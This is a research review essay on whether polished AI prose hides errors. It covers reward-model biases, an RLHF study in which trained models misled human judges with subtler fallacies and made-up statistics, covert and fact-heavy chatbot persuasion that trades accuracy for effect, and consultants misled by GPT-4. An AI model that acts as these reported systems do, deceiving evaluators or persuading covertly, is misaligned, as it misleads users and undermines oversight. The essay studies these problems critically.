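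The 589 participants rated how likely statements were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation. The verdict was sometimes wrong, and the explanation then defended it. The main analysis used 28 news headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two sets of explanations did not differ reliably in word count or in grade level, a readability measure.

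Wrong verdicts were more persuasive when they came with deceptive explanations. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. With true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The researchers also sorted the explanations by whether they were logically valid. They called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's verdict was right, and invalid otherwise. Suppose a headline says a city has closed all its libraries, and the AI calls it false. "The central library is open today" would be a valid explanation, even if it was untrue. "The mayor has always praised libraries" would be invalid, because a mayor who praises libraries can still close them.

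People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. Danry and colleagues infer that some readers noticed the missing logical connection. If so, well-formed sentences did not stop those readers from responding to the logic. The researchers recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments.

The results for true headlines make this less convincing. Here the deceptive explanation argued that the headline was false, so readers who noticed that its logic was invalid should have believed the headline more. Belief was instead 0.31 points lower, although this could easily be due to chance. Perhaps a disconnected explanation made people doubt the headline, whichever verdict it was meant to support. There were also only 28 deceptive explanations, about seven for each combination of true or false headline and valid or invalid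 logic, so a few unusual ones could have produced either result.

The paper's title refers to another finding, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. If a person already thinks a true headline is probably true, honest feedback can increase her belief only a little, but deceptive feedback can reduce it a lot. The larger change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the deceptive explanations were better argued or better written.

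People who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not reliably less susceptible to deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew a headline's subject well were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated what they knew. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found that people who said they were relying on an AI's explanation trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59 out of 7), while those relying on their own knowledge trusted wrong answers much less.

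*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested 80 people on which earlier steps in an AI reasoning text had influenced a later one when the model produced the text. Education made no difference to how well they did, and neither a background in science or mathematics nor spending longer on the questions helped. But a reader can misjudge which steps influenced which and still see whether the stated reasons support the conclusion, just as a board member can assess the homework letter without knowing how the parent came to write it.

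### The experiment nobody has reported

Many researchers suspect that fluency itself hides errors. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with qualities such as relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. The researchers concluded that well-formed answers could pass as credible despite their errors. But they did not test the same answers in rougher prose, so the evaluators may have missed errors because the tasks were hard. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but reports that none of the studies it covered had tested this directly.

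Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), in *Eclipsing Expertise*, propose a direct test. Groups of experts would make a decision with help from an AI system. Every group would get the same analysis, including the same logical error, but some would get it in more fluent language. If those experts missed the error more often, the prose would be the likely cause. The proposal, for an information systems conference, describes expected contributions, and the researchers do not appear to have published any results.

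Their design may still leave the central question open. Unless some experts read an error-free analysis in each style, a higher miss rate won't show whether fluency makes experts worse at telling flawed analyses from sound ones or only more likely to accept any analysis.

The less fluent version would also have to be clear enough for experts to follow, and the researchers could check that both groups understood the analysis's claims.

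Such an experiment would need many more experts than these studies have typically recruited; the physician trial had 44 participants. Suppose that polish lowers d′ from 1.05 to 0.25, as it does for the less discerning readers in the invented example of rough and polished prose. If each expert judged one text, researchers would need about 80 experts for each of the four combinations of style and soundness, or roughly 330 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If polish had half that effect, they would need about four times as many. They would need fewer if each expert judged several texts, but the experts would then learn that some texts contain errors and might read more suspiciously than they do at work.

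In the table below, only the proposed experiment varies fluency while keeping the content the same.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Can it separate sensitivity from response bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* | Emotional wording of fallacious arguments | Whether readers flagged and named the fallacy, and how convincing they found the argument | No, because it had no sound arguments |
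| Friedman and colleagues | Correctness and length of AI responses | Whether readers judged each response correct | Yes, but with 24 people and 15 responses |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Correctness of ChatGPT's advice | Quality of physicians' reasoning and diagnoses | No, because physicians did not judge the advice itself |
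| *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* | Which AI system gave the diagnosis | Trust in wrong outputs and distrust of correct ones | Yes, but the systems differed in content as well as style |
| Danry and colleagues | Honesty, presence and logical validity of explanations | Belief in true and false headlines | Partly, because people rated the headlines and not the reasoning |
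| Essaied and colleagues (proposed) | Fluency of an AI system's analysis | Whether experts detect a logical error | Only if some experts see an error-free analysis |

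## Does training on human approval make errors harder to see?

People may miss errors in AI-written text partly because of how developers train the models. For most chatbots, this training includes rewarding answers that people approve of. If people approve of answers that only look right, the training will produce more of them.

The usual way to train a language model on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate program that scores any answer. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

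The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the scores only by influencing the raters' choices.

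In the final step, a penalty keeps the language model from changing too much, and a number called β sets its strength. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result of this trade-off:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(score / β)

The smaller β is, the more a given lead in score changes what the model writes.

Suppose raters compare short answers about what a long study of homework found, but have no time to read the study. They can't tell which answers are right, but they choose the better-written one 70% of the time. The reward model will then score well-written answers ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than poorly written ones, and correctness won't affect the score. If half of the model's answers were well written before training and β is 0.25, about 97% will be well written afterwards, but they will be right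 no more often than before.

If raters can sometimes check the answers, that helps only a little. Suppose they choose the right answer 60% of the time when both are equally well written. Being right then adds 0.41 points, and raters still prefer a well-written wrong answer to a clumsy right one 61% of the time. A model can also nearly always improve its writing, but it can give more right answers only if it can find them.

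### What raters and reward models prefer

Real raters favour some features of style, though each has a modest effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, a website backed by the French government where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. Its fullest analysis covered 127,092 votes and controlled for which model wrote each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 53%. The same increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 17% higher odds, and in length with 8%. Readability formulas added little explanatory power.

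Better answers may contain more bold text, so these figures don't prove that formatting sways people. Zilinskas and colleagues also found that bold text mattered much less when people voted after several exchanges with the chatbots. But people chose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continued may have differed in other ways from those who stopped.

People may not realise how much some of these features matter to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated priorities with their ratings of AI responses. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although the survey of priorities did not include it.

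Reward models can exaggerate such preferences or get them wrong. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Across the features they studied, more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's preferences but at −0.12 with people's. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The models may have learned from that slight preference. On the pairs the researchers made, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters more than half the time for both jargon and vagueness.

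If a reward model favours jargon that people dislike, users can see the jargon in the trained model's answers and complain. Biases that raters and reward models share are more worrying, because people checking the finished model are likely to miss the same errors the raters missed.

Training on human approval could make errors harder to see by rewarding confidence. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on answers with and without an opening phrase like "I'm not entirely sure". All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When the researchers hedged the correct answers instead, the reward models' accuracy at picking them fell by an average of 22.6%. Training a model on such scores would discourage it from expressing doubt, which is one of the few signs in a text that show readers where to look for a mistake.

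### Attempts to correct for style

The simplest correction is to subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with a small version of Llama 3.2, and the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither. Hedges add words, so a model penalized for length may drop them.

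Other developers choose their training data to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models trained this way have the opposite bias, and sometimes prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. They also tested a correction that needs no retraining, in which they found and removed the direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to wordiness or hedging. This reduced both biases and barely changed average accuracy on a standard test, which was 70.1% before and 69.3% to 70.1% after.

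Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature is marked as worse. Disagreement with human raters fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Another approach is to improve the ratings. Raters find long texts hard to compare, so *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that breaks long answers into separate claims.

Researchers can't easily tell whether any of these corrections has worked. They usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but the language model they train with it will write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set can't distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved to another feature. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell the two apart.

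Correcting for style can also remove useful information. Compar:IA adjusts its public ranking for length and formatting by default. Zilinskas and colleagues compared adjusted and unadjusted rankings with seven tests of ability and found that the adjusted rankings matched the tests no better than the unadjusted ones.

### Do people approve more wrong answers?

Raters' preferences for style matter here only if they lead to models whose errors people miss. In the best-known test of this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers.

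In the reading task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, APPS, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own tests.

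The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model that imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments on this task or a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site like Compar:IA. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the task's two simplest tests, because their judges mostly relied on a few simple tests.

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them. The wrong-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that people judged to be right, rose by 24.1 percentage points in the reading task with the task-specific reward, and by 18.3 points in programming. (The paper's abstract writes these as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but in relative terms the increases were about 60%.)

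A wrong-approval rate can rise for a harmless reason. Suppose a model makes 20 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in 100 answers, and people approve 10% of the obvious errors and 60% of the subtle ones. Their wrong-approval rate is 35%. If training eliminates the obvious errors, the rate rises to 60%, although the model is more accurate and people now approve 12 wrong answers instead of 14. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

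Their other figures help to show whether people became less discerning or only more accepting. Approving another wrong output adds an error of judgment, while approving another correct output removes one. If the outputs were correct equally often before and after training, the changes in approvals and errors therefore show roughly how many of the additional approvals went to wrong outputs and how many to correct ones. The last two columns of the table give these estimates, in percentage points of all outputs.

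| Task and training reward | Wrong-approval rate | Change in approvals | Change in errors of judgment | Additional approvals of wrong outputs | Additional approvals of right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% to 65.1% | +6.0 | +15.6 | +11 | −5 |
| Reading, general | 46.7% to 70.2% | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8 | +1 |
| Programming | 29.6% to 47.9% | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14 | 0 |

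Almost all the additional approvals went to wrong outputs, so people had become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They were putting in at least as much effort as before, since they used the full three minutes for reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But with only ten judges, the increase in errors for programming was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

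Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one option and then the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, their causal fallacies were subtler, and people found their invented evidence more believable. In one of these arguments, the model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which a judge cited as a reason to agree.

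By contrast, the trained model's wrong programs were more tangled and harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests. One program passed all four of a student's tests but only about 27% of the task's full set. Better prose is therefore only one way that training on approval could hide errors. In code, the training may have hidden them by making the programs harder to follow.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much less. This suggests the flawed reward caused most of the problem.

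### The dispute over how the models were trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward was more flawed than it would be in normal practice. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that systems trained on users' feedback have already done so. But they dispute that the experiment shows this happening under standard RLHF.

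When they examined the code, they found that neither reward model in the reading task saw the passage. It saw only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could not check the answer and could reward little except how plausible the argument sounded. (A table in the original paper's appendix lists these inputs without the passage, but the paper does not discuss the omission.)

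The language model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified about 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Without that information, a model can hardly learn to be right more often, but it can learn to argue better. When they repeated the training, the model ended up choosing the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

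They found milder problems in the programming task. The software cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not re-run this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of its result.

Chandna and colleagues corrected and re-ran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage, which required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, that could process longer texts. They also changed the instructions so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%, so they found no support for the original claim.

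In a further run, they kept the new model and instructions but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not improve, but changing the model or the instructions was enough to stop the decline. This weakens their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original result, and suggests that the result was fragile.

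The original team replied that they had designed the study with these flaws deliberately, to imitate real raters who don't have time to check a long article. They said that common training software often cuts texts short, though they agreed that leading labs may have enough computing power to avoid this. They still describe the effect as unintended because they never told the models to deceive people or explicitly rewarded them for it, but they accept that others could define "unintended" differently.

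Their point about raters is reasonable, and it resembles the invented example of raters who haven't read the homework study. But raters who have no time to read a passage differ from a model that has never seen it. The original paper also presented its method as standard, and readers needed to know about the missing text to judge how far the results apply to commercial chatbots.

The re-run involved no human judges. It shows that a model with the relevant text can learn to be right more often, but it did not measure how often people would approve the 28% of its answers that were still wrong. Researchers would have to repeat the timed judgments with the corrected model to find out. Until they do, the best-known demonstration of the problem is in doubt, although the theoretical reasons to worry about it are sound.

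The correction would also be harder to apply to arguments like the homework letter. Developers can give a reward model the passage that answers a reading question, but no passage settles whether a school district should stop giving homework. For questions like that, training may have to rely on raters who can judge the reasoning.

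## Is AI persuasive because of its style or because of what it says?

If the parent asks the chatbot for the strongest possible case against homework, and not just a cleaner letter, the chatbot will change the letter's content as well as its prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) divides the features that make a message persuasive into content, structure and style. Most large experiments on AI persuasion let all three vary together.

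If people respond mainly to style, AI should persuade better than a human writer even when it offers no more facts or reasons. If they respond mainly to content, AI's advantage should grow as it supplies more facts and shrink when researchers remove them.

### The first comparisons

Early models were not clearly more persuasive than human writers. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 4,829 Americans were given short messages in November and December 2022. The AI messages came from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Two of the experiments also included messages by ordinary people. On a scale from 0 to 100, support for a smoking ban rose by 3.6 points with the AI messages and 3.4 with the human ones. Support for an assault weapons ban rose by 1.8 points with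 the AI messages and 2.4 with the human ones. Both differences were well within what chance could produce.

Nearly all readers of the AI messages assumed that a person had written them, and they thought this person was better informed, more logical and less angry than readers of the human messages thought their authors were. The AI messages also had more long words and a reading level about one school year higher. But they were no more persuasive than the human messages. Bai and colleagues' analysis suggests that seeming logical and well informed did help the AI messages, but that the human messages made up for it by seeming more original. The researchers caution that this kind of analysis is poor at identifying causes.

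*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to say whether AI or people are more persuasive overall. In later experiments with newer models, AI was clearly more persuasive than people, at least in conversation.

### Counting the claims

The most detailed evidence about content comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which studied 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, and most then discussed it with one of 19 language models before rating it again. The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions at random. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible, while others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present plenty of facts and evidence.

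Telling the model to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points compared with a control group, while the basic instruction moved them by 8.3. Telling it to appeal to moral values worked less well than the basic instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which the model first draws out the person's own views.

Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o (a gap of 2.9 points) and 52% more persuasive for GPT-4.5 (3.6 points). These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinions by about seven points, roughly two thirds of the effect of conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, found no clear advantage for interaction. A model can also fit more facts into a conversation, so the advantage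 may not come from the exchange itself.

To test whether facts explained the results, the researchers measured "information density", which they defined as the number of fact-checkable claims the model made in a conversation. GPT-4o identified the claims in each message and found 466,769 claims in total. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. Despite its name, the measure is a total rather than a rate per hundred words, so a long, rambling conversation can score higher than a short one full of facts.

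Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, at a rate of about 0.3 points per additional claim. The researchers then estimated how much of the difference in persuasiveness between all their conditions the claims could explain. They predicted the average number of claims in each condition from its model, training, instruction and use of personal information, and used that number to predict people's opinions after the conversation. They compared this prediction with a baseline that ignored the number of claims and with the best prediction they could make from the conditions themselves. The comparison amounts to this:

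share explained = (R² with claims − R² of baseline) / (R² of best prediction − R² of baseline)

R² is the proportion of the variation in opinions that a statistical model accounts for. In an invented example where the baseline has an R² of 0.700, the best prediction 0.725 and the prediction from claims 0.711, claims explain 0.011 of the 0.025 improvement over the baseline, or 44%. The actual estimate was also 44%, and it rose to 75% among AI models trained for conversation by their own developers. These percentages refer to differences between conditions, not between people, whose opinions depended mostly on what they had thought beforehand.

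The analysis can't show that style is unimportant. A language model wrote the text in every condition, and all but some of the smallest models probably wrote fluently. A feature that barely varies can't explain much of the variation in persuasiveness, even if the models would persuade nobody without it.

### Taking the facts away

Lin and colleagues tested this more directly by stopping a fluent model from using facts. In their *Nature* study, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, chatbots argued for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. According to Science in Poland, barring the model from citing facts and data cut its persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. If the persuasion had come mostly from fluent prose, the effect should have shrunk much less.

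Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general. A person who had to argue for a candidate without mentioning facts would probably sound evasive too.

Two experiments with 19,145 people provide the main evidence against the idea that more facts always help. They reused the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study, which told models to present facts, and found no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. The facts instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok models a little, but with it GPT-5 raised the share of people who agreed with it by 11 percentage points, compared with 20 under the plain instruction.

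Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Using explicit sources, evidence and numbers had no detectable association with how far people changed their minds. Urging people to take concrete action had the strongest positive association, while challenging people and acknowledging uncertainty were both associated with less persuasion. Chen and colleagues warn against reading these associations as causes. A chatbot may make more concessions to people who resist it, and may suggest writing to a politician only when someone already seems to agree. The result for uncertainty therefore does not establish that a confident style is more persuasive.

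Their findings don't directly contradict the claim counts, because a chatbot can make 20 checkable claims without naming a source or giving a number. Newer models may also give so many facts by default that asking for more adds little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found 2.01 claims per message with a newer model, versus 0.70 in the 2025 study, but it did not compare the models under controlled conditions.

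### AI against champion debaters

Comparisons between AI and people are more useful for judging style, because the prose differs as well as the content. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed a topic by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

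The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. In the same experiment, they limited some of the AI models to replies about as short and slow as a debater's.

| Persuader | Average words per reply | Average delay | Claims per conversation | Effect on opinions compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
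| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 | 4.2 points smaller |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | About 5 | 4.1 points smaller |

(The debaters' number of claims is an estimate, based on the paper's report that coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%.)

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, even though it still wrote like a language model. If polish had been the source of its advantage, it should have kept at least part of it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no reliable advantage over people. AI also used fewer words that express conviction than people did and hedged less, but neither difference explained why it was more persuasive.

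This is the best evidence that AI persuades mainly through how much it says, but it is incomplete. The restriction reduced length and speed along with the number of claims, and shorter replies leave less room for explanation. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. Still, the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive, so the debaters must have persuaded more with each claim. They may have chosen their points more carefully or responded better to what the other person had just written.

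The table also shows that the total number of claims matters more than the number per word. The restricted AI made about 12 claims in some 350 words, while the unrestricted AI made about 37 in some 1,900. The restricted AI therefore made more claims per word but persuaded people less.

Facts may matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In the last of the four experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and AI by about 21p. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. But Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no evidence that supplying information led more people to act, for instance by signing petitions or donating, though it did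 change attitudes. A model's effects on attitudes also did not predict its effects on behaviour.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

A fluent chatbot that says little about an issue seems to change few minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

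The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. When the researchers treated one of the survey questions as a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Much of the gap arose because basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Even among those who received the argument, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion packed with information. In a typical conversation with covert persuasion, the sentences naming basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

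This fits the explanation based on content, since the covert arguments were presumably as well written as the open ones. But they also had to be unobtrusive, and many participants had weeks to forget them before the final survey. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many, yet were no more persuaded. Even these people averaged fewer than two conversations containing covert arguments, which may be too few to show any benefit from extra reasons.

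Content appears to matter more than style in political conversations, but there is also evidence that style persuades. Editing alone made people more willing to compensate the writers of complaints, and readers found GPT-4o's messages truer than human ones even when the arguments matched. Style may make a message modestly more persuasive when the content is fixed, but the number of claims can make a much larger difference when a model is free to add them.

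### More persuasion, less accuracy

If AI persuades mainly by making many claims, the accuracy of those claims matters. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate every claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at 0.84. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

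Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than a version from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among a model's replies. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2. Like training on human approval, this method selected text for its effect on people without selecting for accuracy.

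False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it produced more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested that a model pushed for more and more facts makes inaccurate claims because it eventually runs out of accurate ones.

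The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points without making the models less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

Even so, the most persuasive conditions in the 2025 study produced roughly six to seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions. These estimates come from averages of 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, in the most persuasive conditions, and 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conditions.

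If the chatbot added 22 claims to the homework letter, a board member who spent five minutes checking each one would need almost two hours for that letter alone. Asking the parent to rewrite it in plain language would make the claims easier to find and understand but no quicker to check, so a rule against polished prose would leave most of this problem unsolved.

### A changed mind is not a missed flaw

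None of these experiments shows how often people overlook bad reasoning, because none sorted the arguments into strong and weak ones. Good arguments should change minds too. If the longer letter gave the board 15 true and relevant findings about homework, a member might be right to move towards the parent's position, even though she had noticed that evidence from two schools proves very little.

The experiments show that AI can move people in opposite directions on the same question. In Velez and colleagues' open conversations, people who favoured a basic income became less favourable, and people who opposed it became more favourable. The two sides can't both be right about whether to adopt the policy, so being persuasive doesn't make an argument sound. But there are real reasons on both sides, and a person who hears only one side's reasons can sensibly move towards it. Looking for flaws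 in what the chatbot wrote won't show her the reasons it left out.

The 2026 experiments come closer to measuring discernment. After each conversation, participants rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues found that these ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. Participants apparently could barely tell which partners were giving them false information.

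That is a failure to detect false premises. Detecting them usually takes outside knowledge, whereas a reader can spot the homework letter's generalisation from two schools without it. A long list of claims could still distract a board member from that generalisation, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections. But when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI had kept 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders 5%. If AI had left people less time to think, one would expect its effect to fade faster than the human persuaders' effect, since attitudes that people form without much thought tend to be less stable.

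It is also unclear why more claims persuade people. Each claim might strengthen the case a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one reason that matters to a particular person. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing them. The data fit all three explanations, but only the last would clearly be a lapse of judgment. Researchers could test for it by adding claims that are true but irrelevant to the conclusion. Only readers who go by the number of claims should find the longer version more convincing.

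## What happens when strategic advice is written with AI?

Strategic advice is about choices whose outcomes nobody can be sure of, such as which product to invest in or whether to enter a new market. The people who ask for it rarely find out for certain whether it was right. A company's managers may wait five years for the results of an investment, and by then prices, staff and competitors will have changed too. They also see only the results of the option they chose. If they invest in sportswear, they never learn what the same money would have done for children's clothes.

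Unlike most recipients of strategic advice, the school board could test it, by stopping homework in some schools and comparing their scores with the rest. A company can't run that kind of trial on a merger. Its managers have to judge the advice when they get it, and the written argument is often their main evidence. Many of the premises will be guesses about what customers or rivals will do, which nobody can look up.

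Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that there is very little evidence on how far AI's progress extends to "fuzzy" tasks, meaning those that are hard to evaluate. He also argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to the real world. Strategic advice could be an exception, because its recipients have usually asked for it and intend to act on it.

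### A business case with a right answer

Researchers can test strategic advice against a known right answer by inventing the case. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) asked 373 early-career consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consulting firm, to advise the chief executive of an invented company. Each consultant used a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders to choose the brand with the most potential for growth and suggest ways to improve it. The spreadsheet seemed complete on its own, but details in the interviews pointed to a different answer.

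The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4 (the version available in April 2023), or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. The consultants had good reason to try hard, because the top fifth earned a favourable note to their supervisors and the bottom 5% lost a credit that counted towards their annual bonus.

BCG consultants marked each recommendation as right or wrong. Separately, business students and BCG consultants who had not taken part scored each one from 1 to 10 on how clear, persuasive and coherent it was. The researchers did not tell these graders which brand was the right choice.

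| | Right recommendations | Average coherence when right | Average coherence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.95 | 5.33 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 with guidance | 60.0% | 7.4 | 6.8 |

(The coherence scores in the last two rows are approximate. They add the paper's estimates of AI's effect, which adjust for differences between consultants, to the averages for people who worked without it.)

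Consultants with GPT-4 were right less often than those without AI, but their recommendations scored higher for coherence. They also finished sooner, in 26 to 31 minutes on average, compared with 38. Guidance on using GPT-4 seems to have made consultants less accurate, although the difference between those who received it and those who had GPT-4 alone could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

Without AI, right recommendations scored about 0.6 points higher than wrong ones. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it, so on average they also scored about a point higher than right ones written without it.

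Suppose a chief executive gets two memos that recommend different brands, one written with GPT-4 and one without, and exactly one of them is right. On the experiment's figures, the memo written without AI is right about 74% of the time. But if she chooses the memo that seems more coherent, she will usually choose the one written with GPT-4. If coherence scores follow a bell curve and vary as much as they did among consultants without AI, she will pick the right memo about 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. If both memos were written without AI, she would pick the right one about 58% of the time.

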